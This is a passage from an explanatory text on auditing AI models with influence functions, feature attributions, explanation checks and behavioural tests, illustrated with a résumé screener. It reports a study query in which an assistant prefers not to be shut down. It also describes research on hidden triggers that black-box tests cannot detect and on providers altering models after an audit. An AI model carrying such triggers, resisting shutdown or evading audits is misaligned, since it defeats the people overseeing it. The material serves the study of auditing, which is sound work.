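Both gaps come from linearising, which replaces a curve with a straight line. The gap in θ comes from the term that vanished at ε = 0. Removing the 10 also reduces the curvature from 1 to 3/4, and dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives the exact shift, −2. Koh and Liang keep this term through most of their derivation and drop it at the end because it is negligible when ε is small. The gap in the loss arises because the formula extends the slope at θ = 4 in a straight line, while the actual loss reaches its minimum at θ = 3 and then rises again. Using the exact shift of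 −2 with this straight line would make the loss prediction worse.

The gaps are large because removing one of the four points removes a quarter of the total weight. If the 10 were one of 1,000 numbers with the same mean, the formula would predict a change of −0.006 in the loss on 3, and the true change would be −0.00599. A language model's corpus has hundreds of millions of texts, so this source of error hardly matters for a single text.

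The gap between the predicted and true shifts can matter again when we remove groups of texts. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, state the usual assumption that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of the effects of removing its members. If we remove both the 1 and the 10 from the original four numbers, the predicted shifts are +0.75 and −1.5, a total of −0.75. The true shift is −1.5, to a mean of 2.5. A screener's tendency to mark down applicants with employment gaps probably comes from thousands of texts, which a developer would want to remove together.

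### Approximating the Hessian

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which would fill about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. Zhu and Cangelosi note that inverting a p × p matrix takes on the order of p³ operations. For this model, that is about 5 × 10²⁹ operations.

However, the formula only requires the product of the inverse and a gradient. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹∇L(q, θ) once per query, using an iterative method that never writes out H, and multiply the result by each training gradient. This works for small models. For large ones, Grosse and colleagues object that each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient and that an accurate result can take thousands of iterations.

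Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature can be zero or negative in some directions, and the derivation above no longer applies. Grosse and colleagues substitute the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and add a small positive number to the curvature in every direction. The formula then estimates how the finished model would shift if the developer adjusted it to fit one text better or worse while holding its other outputs and its weights close to their present values, rather than how it would change if retrained from scratch. Researchers have to test experimentally how well these scores match actual retraining.

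The simplest approximation, gradient similarity, ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of the text's gradient and the query's gradient. A training step on a text moves the weights against that text's gradient, so the product measures how much one such step would lower the query's loss. But ignoring curvature can put texts in the wrong order. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 10 for the first and 1 for the second, and the query's gradient is (2, 1). Text A has gradient (1, 0) and text B has gradient (0, 1). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature gives A 0.2 and B 1. The training data as a whole strongly constrain the first weight, so A has little effect on it.

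TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, estimates the curvature from gradients that it has first compressed. It processes the gradient of every training text and every query in four steps:

- It divides each entry by that entry's typical size, which the training program has already recorded, so that a few unusually large entries don't dominate.
- It compresses the billions of entries to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the products between gradients.
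- It scales down the directions in which gradients are commonly large, using a mixture of training gradients and query gradients.
- It scales the result to length 1.

The influence score is the product of the two processed gradients. The third step uses query gradients because queries for one task have a lot in common. Every query to the résumé screener contains the same instruction and ends in yes or no, so without this correction, texts that merely resemble the format could fill the top of the list. The last step stops long documents with large gradients from dominating every list, but the score then no longer estimates a change in loss. In the four-number example, scaling to length 1 would give every number a score of 1 or −1, so the 10 would look no more influential than the 2.

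K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closer to the Hessian. It treats the layers as independent, so each layer has its own smaller Hessian. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two lists, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these lists vary independently, so it can describe the layer's curvature with one matrix for the inputs and one for the outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, and its full Hessian would have about 4 million billion entries. The two K-FAC matrices have 272 million entries in total, and inverting each of them is enough to invert the layer's approximate Hessian.

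EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. Sindlinger and colleagues used plain K-FAC in their main experiments and compared it with EK-FAC in a small test with 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical phenomenon. The two methods' rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher when both handled the gradients in the same way.

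| Method | Treatment of curvature | Passes over the training data before scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores it | None |
| TrackStar | Estimates it from compressed gradients | One |
| K-FAC | Uses two small matrices per layer | One |
| EK-FAC | As K-FAC, then measures each direction again | Two |

All four methods also need the gradient of every training text that they score.

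### Influence in models of up to 52 billion weights

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues, working mainly at Anthropic, used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. For each query, they estimated how much adding another copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of a given answer. They computed influence only through the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time and hold most of a model's weights.

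EK-FAC removed one bottleneck, but influence functions still need the gradients of the training sequences. Computing them for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the work. The first kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute but misses any influence from texts that express a related idea in other words. The second compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory together, and each training gradient could be computed once and used for all of them. This let them scan at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, which is still only a fraction of the corpus.

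The most influential training sequences varied with the size of the model. In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that it must be shut down, and the assistant answers that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with the query. One was about a coalition government that had lost its majority and had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from the crew, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Both shared a theme with the query but few words. The pattern recurred in queries about programming, mathematics and other languages. However, the evidence for it comes from reading the top of each list, and Grosse and colleagues generally left out sequences whose influence came from just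 a few tokens. Those sequences often looked irrelevant, and it was unclear whether they were errors or real influences.

Influence was also spread across many training sequences. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries whose scores were plotted for the largest model, no single sequence would have raised the answer's probability by a factor of 2.7 or more. A developer may therefore not find one bad document that explains the screener's behaviour.

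Many of the queries came from conversations with an AI assistant, but Grosse and colleagues analysed four pretrained models that were smaller than the one behind the assistant. These models had not undergone the fine-tuning (further training on selected examples or human preferences) that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They say their results concern how a response became part of the model's "initial repertoire", and do not explain why the finished assistant chose it over another. An audit of the screener would have the same gap if its developer had fine-tuned it on past hiring decisions.

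In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the formula to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. They treat fine-tuning as if it had included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. The formula then uses one inverse Hessian to estimate how a pretraining text affects the pretrained weights, and another to estimate how those weights affect the fine-tuned ones. They applied the method to dolly-v2-3b, a public model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The penalty is an assumption added afterwards, so the scores depend on the weights having stayed close to their pretrained values during fine-tuning.

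### What an auditor would need, and what it costs

An auditor needs the weights, the training corpus, and enough computing power to take a gradient for each text in the corpus. An auditor who has the weights but not the corpus could still score any text they hold, because the formula also applies to adding a text, and could estimate the curvature from similar public data. The score would show what the text would do if the developer added it, but not whether the developer had ever used it.

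Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to "unrolled differentiation" that the budget allows. Unrolled differentiation runs backpropagation through the entire training process and requires copies of the model saved during training. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final weights, so outsiders can use unrolled differentiation only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

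Chang and colleagues showed in 2024 that searching a complete pretraining corpus is feasible. They applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, of its training data. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, but once stored they could be reused for any number of queries. An influential passage often doesn't state the fact in question. For example, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be guessing from the association between names and nationalities.

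Bergson, an open-source library released in 2026 by Quirke and colleagues, makes these calculations easier and less resource-intensive. It includes the first public implementation of TrackStar. Users can store compressed gradients for repeated searches, or score each text as it is processed and store only the scores, which saves disk space and avoids compression. Bergson also accepts queries about a kind of behaviour instead of one fixed answer. The auditor generates many outputs, has another language model grade how strongly each shows the behaviour, and uses the grades to build a single query gradient. For the screener, the query could be the tendency to penalise employment gaps across many résumés. The result would still depend on the choice of résumés and on the grader.

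*dattri-LLM*, a library by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), mainly improves speed. A layer's gradient for one token is the product of two lists, a fact K-FAC also uses, and storing the lists can take less space than storing the product. For the layer with 64 million weights and a 512-token text, the lists contain about 10 million numbers. The library estimates which form is more efficient for each layer and operation, and switching between them does not reduce accuracy. On average, it processed 3.2 times as much text per second as the fastest alternative, and it ran on models of up to 110 billion weights with four H200 GPUs. However, each of these speed tests scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, and the corpus that Chang and colleagues searched is about 600,000 times larger.

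*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids computing most of the gradients by computing influence scores for a sample of texts and training a small model to predict the rankings from the texts alone. With a target model of 4 billion weights, the small model scored texts 35 times faster than a gradient method on the target itself, and 18 times faster than the same method on a smaller stand-in. Computing the initial gradients and training the small model also take time, so the approach saves time overall only after roughly 7,000 to 25,000 texts, depending on the alternative. However, the small model is trained to reproduce gradient similarities, which leave out the inverse Hessian, and its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text that were missing from its training sample. An auditor looking for a rare source of bad behaviour could therefore miss it if the sample included nothing similar.

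## Mathematical limits: what can be proved about explanations and tests

An attribution can mislead because of a poorly chosen baseline, and a search for influential texts can miss those outside its sample. More care or computing power might fix such faults, but other limits hold even when every calculation is exact. The theorems below establish some of these limits for attribution scores, the explanations companies give with their decisions, and behavioural tests for rare behaviour. All of them describe the worst case among a wide range of possible models, so their relevance to real models depends on how closely those models resemble that case.

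### Attribution scores and nearby inputs

People often read an attribution as a prediction. If experience gets a positive score, they expect more experience to help, and if it gets zero, they expect it to make no difference. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP.

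The methods in this family have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness again means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which can now be a whole collection of inputs, such as the training data:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline)

Linearity concerns models whose output is a sum of terms, one per feature, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p). The terms can be curves of any shape. The method must give feature j the same score in such a model as it would in the model f_j alone.

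Together, the two properties determine every score in a model of this kind. Feature j's score is f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j over the baseline. This score is a difference between two output levels, whereas the effect of a small change in x_j depends on the slope of f_j at that point.

Suppose a screener's score depends only on years of experience and is given by f(t) = 4t(1 − t), where t = 0 means no experience and t = 1 means 20 years. The score rises to 1 at ten years and falls back to 0 at 20, as it might if very experienced applicants were scored as overqualified. For an applicant with 20 years and a baseline of none, the attribution is f(1) − f(0) = 0, the same as for a screener that returns 0 for everyone. But the slope of f is 4 − 8t, which is −4 at t = 1, and an applicant who reported 19 years instead of 20 would score 0.19. The function −4t(1 − t) also gives an attribution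 of 0, but its slope at t = 1 is +4. An attribution of zero is therefore compatible with an output that is falling, rising or flat at the applicant's input as experience increases.

Models that behave identically near the input can also get different attributions. If we change f so that everyone with less than ten years of experience scores 1, the output for applicants with about 20 years stays the same. But the output at the baseline is now 1, so the attribution becomes −1.

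The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, the class contains a model with both. They take a model that depends on one feature, fix its behaviour near the input, and change it elsewhere until the average over the baseline produces the desired score. So a model whose output rises with the feature near the input can have the same attribution as one whose output falls. A user who sees only the attribution and answers "falls" with probability h does so for both models, and is therefore right about the falling model with probability h and about the rising one with probability 1 − h. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user flipped a coin.

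The proof requires a class of models that includes the bent ones. These can be piecewise linear, and ordinary neural networks can produce piecewise linear functions. The feature must also be able to take a range of values around the input, and the baseline must include values outside that range. The theorem is stated for continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof works for discrete features with more than a few values.

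What this means for text depends on the question. A word that is either present or absent has only two values. If the model treats each word separately, a complete and linear method with the empty text as baseline gives exactly the effect of deleting the word. (Once words interact, the scores can mislead about deletion too, as the OR and AND screeners showed.)

Replacing a word is different, because the first name in a résumé can take thousands of values. Suppose a screener's probability of yes is 0.6 for "Ahmed", 0.6 with the name left blank and 0.8 for "Anna", and the name's effect adds to everything else. With the blank as baseline, "Ahmed" gets a score of 0, although "Anna" would have raised the probability by 0.2. Names have no natural order, so "near" means less here than it does for years of experience. But the failure has the same cause, since comparing "Ahmed" with a blank gives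 no information about "Anna".

Switching to another method in the family is unlikely to help much, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) finds that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which integrated gradients were meant to improve on, because the plain gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in the input. This guarantee is less useful for text, which can't change by arbitrarily small steps.

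Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether 19 years would have been better than 20, an auditor needs two runs of the screener, or a few more if its answers are random. Broader questions need more runs. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than its input does, and we want to know whether the output moves by 0.01 anywhere within an input range of 0.05. If it does, it must differ from its original value over a stretch of about 0.02. A random query therefore detects the change with probability 0.4, and five queries detect it with probability 0.92. For ten features that can vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. The number grows exponentially with the number of features.

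### How far trained models escape the theorem

One objection is that training doesn't produce arbitrary models. The theorem shows that the attribution fails for some model, but not that anyone is likely to train such a model.

Bilodeau and colleagues anticipate this with a simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, not picked maliciously. They prove that for suitable baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, take n = 2 and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The attribution is then 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs disagree whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

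They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time within 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the change, and whether they could predict if the feature mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tables, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the questions were local and the trained models fairly simple. On images, every method was close to random guessing. These results weaken the reply, at least for small networks, but the experiments didn't include text datasets or language models.

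Günther and colleagues examine what an auditor must know about a model for a local explanation to be informative. They compare the set of models that fit the auditor's prior knowledge and the observed output with the smaller set that also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the smaller set is less flexible, which they measure by how well its members can fit random labels. If the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, a gradient is not informative. SHAP scores are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

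Gradients and SHAP both become informative if the auditor knows more. For gradients, it is enough to know that the slope is bounded and can't change too quickly. In the example of the experienced applicant, suppose the developer guarantees that the slope changes by at most 8 per unit of t. From the slope of −4 at t = 1, the auditor can deduce that moving to t = 0.95 raises the score by 0.2, give or take 0.01. The true rise is 0.19. Without the guarantee, the auditor can't reliably infer anything about t = 0.95 from the slope. For SHAP, a limit on the depth of the tree helps in a similar way. A developer could also certify that the explanation stays nearly constant throughout a region around the input.

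This supports the view that trained models can be explained if they are simple enough, but any reduction in flexibility counts as informative. Günther and colleagues leave open how tight the guarantee must be before an explanation is useful in practice. Simplicity on a large scale is also not enough. In their example, a nearly straight line has tiny, steep wiggles, and its gradient mostly measures the wiggles.

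One could object that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues answer that explanation methods probe the model at other inputs, so the explanation also depends on the model's behaviour there. The objection seems right for someone who only wants to compare an applicant with a blank résumé, but not for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

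*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging over many models restores stability but gives up some completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes more generally that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

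### Checking the explanations a company hands out

So far, we have assumed that explanations are computed honestly. But a company that explains its hiring decisions, perhaps because the law requires it, has a reason to make them look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, 2024) ask how much data outsiders would need to detect explanations that don't match the model.

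They define a local explanation as a region of inputs plus a simple rule that is supposed to imitate the model within that region. For instance, the company might tell an applicant, "We interview everyone with at least five years of Python and a degree in computing." The region is the set of applicants who meet both conditions, and the rule is that they all get a yes. Gradient methods and LIME fit the definition if we read them as straight-line approximations that hold near the input. Shapley values don't, because they come with neither a region nor a rule for other inputs, so another applicant's result can't contradict them.

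The local loss of an explanation is the share of inputs in its region for which the rule and the model disagree. Outsiders want to know how many of the company's explanations have a local loss above some threshold. In the setting that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study, the outsiders have a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, but can't submit applicants of their own.

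The number of applicants needed to check an explanation then depends on locality, the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region the company uses. Checking an explanation means finding other applicants in its region and comparing their results with the rule. If the region holds 1% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten from it. If it holds one in a million, a sample of a million contains about one. Regions shrink quickly as explanations become more specific. A rule that mentions 20 independent details, each true of half the applicants, covers about one applicant in a million, and a rule with 30 covers about one in a billion.

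Outsiders cannot make up for sparse data by combining weak evidence from many regions with one or two applicants in each, because the proof constructs models for which a handful of points in a region gives no information about whether the rule is accurate. The data needed then grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the locality. With less data, any method of checking will be wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. The formula in the proof contains a factor of 1/2,592, so the guaranteed minimum is well below 1/λ and is large only for very small regions. There is also a checking procedure for which data in proportion to 1/λ are enough.

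Even an honest company can't always avoid small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data that lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. Around a point on the outer sphere, any straight-line rule on a ball-shaped region either misclassifies at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. For d = 20, that is less than one part in a billion. The model is easy to describe, but no local straight-line explanation can be both accurate and checkable from a realistic sample.

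"Auditing Local Explanations is Hard" concludes that users who pool the decisions and explanations they receive can't verify the explanations in complex settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Passing the check wouldn't be enough to justify trust, since a rule can match the model's decisions and still leave out the detail that matters.

An auditor may need only modest extra access, however. The required number of applicants grows so large because the auditor is waiting for random ones to land in a tiny region. With black-box access, the auditor could instead write résumés that fit the region and submit them. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses a standard inequality for this kind of check. With n inputs from the region, the estimate of the rule's accuracy is off by more than Δ with probability at most 2 × exp(−2Δ²n). For an error of five percentage points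 and 95% confidence, that gives 738 résumés, however small the region is. The auditor must still be able to produce realistic résumés from that region, and checking thousands of explanations this way would take a very large number of queries.

### When explanations reduce the work

Yadav and colleagues mainly ask whether honest explanations reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Their auditor checks whether a model uses a particular feature, such as gender. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature until the model answers the two inputs in a pair differently. If this happens for a fraction ε of all such pairs, the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε pairs to find one.

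For a linear model, one explanation can be enough to show whether the model uses a particular feature. Suppose a screener accepts applicants if 2 × (years of Python) + (years of management) − (years out of work) is at least 10. An applicant with values of 3, 2 and 1 scores 7 and is rejected. The company explains the decision by giving the closest profile that would have been accepted, which is 4, 2.5 and 0.5. The difference between the profiles is (1, 0.5, −0.5), exactly half of the weights (2, 1, −1), because the shortest path to a flat boundary is always at right angles to it, in the direction of the weights. An auditor can tell from the negative third entry that the screener penalises gaps in employment, whereas a zero would have meant that it ignores them.

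Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor is a box-shaped region in which the model gives the same answer. In the worst case, the box extends only away from the boundary and gives the auditor no new information. With more typical anchors, Yadav and colleagues needed less than half as many queries in experiments to learn a linear model of income to a given accuracy. For decision trees, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no questions that led to the answer. On a tree with 188 nodes trained on the same income data, their auditor needed an average of 11 queries to establish that the tree used gender, compared with 248 for random pairs. On a larger tree for credit default, it needed 54 instead of 905.

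These reductions depend on the model being simple and the explanation being true. A path through a decision tree fully explains the decision, which no attribution does for a language model. A language model also has no flat decision boundary, so the closest accepted résumé would be little help in predicting how the model treats other applicants.

If the company might lie about its explanations, Yadav and colleagues recommend ignoring anchors. By the inequality above, verifying one anchor to within 1% at 95% confidence takes about 18,000 queries. If 1% of pairs respond to the feature, testing about 300 random pairs will detect this with the same confidence, without using any of the company's explanations.

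### Rare triggers

The figure of 300 comes from a calculation that applies to behavioural tests in general. Suppose a screener rejects anyone whose résumé mentions a certain small town, and a fraction ε of the test résumés mention it. The probability that m random test résumés all miss the town is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). To bring this down to η, the auditor needs about

m = ln(1/η) / ε

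résumés. If one résumé in 10,000 mentions the town and the auditor wants a 95% chance of encountering it, then ln 20 is about 3 and m is about 30,000. For a 99% chance, it is about 46,000. An auditor who tests 1,000 résumés has a 90% chance of missing the town entirely. A screener that handles a million similar résumés a year will meet it about 100 times.

This is the favourable case, in which the trigger works every time and the auditor recognises the behaviour. If the screener rejected only one in ten of the applicants from the town that it would otherwise have accepted, the auditor would need about 300,000 résumés to see one such rejection. A single rejection also hardly stands out unless the auditor compares it with the decision on the same résumé naming a different town.

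The calculation also assumes that test inputs resemble the ones the model will receive in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies what happens when they don't, for example when developers test a self-driving car mostly in dry weather and a customer uses it in a snowy region. The tester has to estimate how much harm a model will do in use. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when a trigger is present. If no test input contains the trigger, both models give the same outputs, and no analysis of those outputs can tell the models apart.

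Srivastava proves a lower bound on the error of passive testers, who draw their inputs at random. In the worse of the two cases, their average error is at least a quarter of the extra harm the trigger would cause in use, multiplied by the probability that no test input contains the trigger. Suppose the employer opens an office in the small town, so that one applicant in ten now mentions it, while still only one test input in 10,000 does. The model with the trigger would then wrongly reject up to 10% of applicants. After 1,000 tests, the auditor's estimate of the percentage wrongly rejected would still be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models.

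Adaptive testers use earlier answers to choose each new input, which should give them an advantage. Srivastava removes this advantage by spreading the trigger at random over the possible inputs, so every new input has the same small probability of containing it, whatever the tester has learned. However, this makes the trigger on average as rare in use as in testing, so the minimum error is a quarter of a much smaller amount of harm, and it falls further as the number of queries grows. With the same figures as before, it is about a thousandth of the minimum for passive testers. This bound matters only if a single failure would be catastrophic.

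Most faults one would expect in a screener also aren't scattered at random. A penalty for a town, a surname or a gap in employment has a pattern, and a tester who deliberately varies such details can find it far sooner than the formula suggests. Srivastava says the results concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have such triggers. Whether adaptive testing does better against more realistic classes of model is still an open question.

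Testing is harder when the provider is dishonest. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that can change its model after the audit, as long as the model still gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. If the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing queries is better than random sampling at guaranteeing that acceptance rates stay equal between groups. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with secret information could hide a trigger that no efficient black-box tester would find.

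Srivastava proves a positive result for white-box access, but it assumes a probe that already detects the hidden trigger in the model's internals better than chance and whose error rates are known. Building such a probe for a trigger that nobody has seen is the hard part. The result also assumes that the tester has a sample of inputs from actual use. If the probe is right 90% of the time, whether or not the trigger is present, the formula requires about 62,000 such inputs to estimate the harm to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. A black-box tester with the same inputs could run the model on them and count the harmful outputs, and 738 would be enough by the inequality used for anchors. The theorem therefore does not show that looking inside the model is better when both testers have the same inputs. The advantage of a probe would be recognising triggers that the tester's inputs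 don't set off, which the theorem does not cover.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Pass-or-fail results don't show how likely a model was to fail on each prompt. Two prompts may both get harmless answers even if the chance of a harmful one was one in a billion for the first prompt and one in a thousand for the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures in much larger sets of prompts than those tested.

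One forecasting method uses the highest probabilities in the test set and how they grow with the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the prompts become ten times rarer. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect the same proportional shrinkage at the next steps, to about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The method therefore forecasts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a roughly 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer. A tester with 1,000 prompts could make this forecast without having seen any harmful answers.

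Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models, with prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 prompts to forecast the worst probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all settings, the method underestimated the worst probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

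Most of the experiments used log-probabilities, and without them the method requires many sampled answers. In a smaller experiment without log-probabilities, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts also rely on test prompts and real prompts coming from the same source, so they don't cover the case of the new office in the small town.

Extrapolating from output probabilities works only if many prompts almost produce the dangerous behaviour for each one that does. Requests for forbidden instructions seem to be like this, since a model that refuses usually keeps a small probability of complying. The trigger in Srivastava's proofs is different because, without it, the model's output probabilities are exactly those of a safe model, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A screener's rule against one town could be of either kind. If the screener also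 marks down neighbouring towns a little, the probabilities will give some warning. If it reacts only to that one name, the tester again needs 30,000 résumés or a good guess.

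## Planted-cue experiments: do input attributions find what the model uses?

The impossibility theorems show that an attribution can mislead for some possible model. To learn how often attributions mislead for models that people actually train, experimenters need cases where they already know the right explanation. They can create such cases by planting a cue, which means adding to the training data an artificial feature that determines the answer. They then check that the trained model relies on this feature and test whether an attribution ranks it first.

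### Cues the experimenters know about

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used this design on text classifiers. They started with three real datasets: short excerpts from film reviews, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. To make a synthetic example, they copied a text, inserted one of two invented tokens at a random position and set the label according to the token, whatever the text said. The synthetic examples made each dataset 20% larger.

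Other planted cues used two tokens. In one version, a token determined the label only if a second special token was also present. In another, the order of the two tokens determined the label. Real cues can also depend on a combination of tokens. For example, classifiers trained on film reviews learn to ignore most of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although a 3 on its own means little.

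The researchers then checked that the models depended on the cue. On a test set where every text contained it, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models of the same design, trained without the synthetic examples, scored 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing, so the near-perfect scores must have come from the cue.

Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the cue's tokens that an attribution puts at the top of its ranking. For a two-token cue, a method that ranks only one of the tokens in the top two scores 0.5. They tested BERT, an early language model that uses attention, and an LSTM, an older network that reads a text one token at a time. For each model, they ran nine tests of each method, one for each combination of three datasets and three kinds of cue.

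| Method | Precision on BERT | Precision on the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (overall size) | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

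The plain gradient was easily the best on BERT. On the LSTM it usually found only one token of a two-token cue. In the toxic comments, a reader would have had to go an average of 13 or 26 places down its list, depending on the type of cue, to see both tokens.

Small choices in the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. A gradient is a long list of numbers for each token, and the results in the table use their overall magnitude. Averaging the numbers instead cut precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Bastings and colleagues point out that other researchers had used this average and concluded that gradients were poor at finding planted tokens.

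Attributions can find what a model uses, at least when the cue is a word or two and the model depends on it completely. But success on one model is weak evidence that they will work on another. A developer could repeat the experiment by planting cues in a copy of their own model, which an outside auditor usually can't do. The results also come from one training run per model, and the models are tiny compared with current ones.

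### Cues nobody has been told about

In these tests, the experimenters knew which tokens to look for, but an auditor has to notice an unknown cue in a map that may also highlight many harmless features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with image classifiers. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. They counted a model as dependent on a cue if adding the cue to images that the model had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class, and as normal if it moved less than 10%.

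The attribution maps highlighted the tag when the model depended on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means identical, and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. For the hand X-rays, the four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on dependent models and 0.46 to 0.61 on normal ones. For the dogs, plain-gradient maps scored slightly higher on the normal model (0.76) than on the dependent one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

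Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier depended on a planted cue and participants had not been warned about possible cues, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with attribution maps, so the maps made people more cautious but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median for attribution maps was still 3. The only warned group to reject the model, with a median of 2, used a method that tests for a concept the user has named. Influence functions, which showed participants the most influential training images, did no better than the maps.

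*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper, disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Such cues may also be easier to notice in text than in images. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined with LIME relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which a reader would find odd in a decision about religion even without a warning. But a cue that looks like a sensible reason would not stand out in this way. If a résumé screener used the name of a particular university as a stand-in for applicants' social class, a recruiter might see that name at the top of the attribution list and see no problem.

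### Attributions when there is nothing to find

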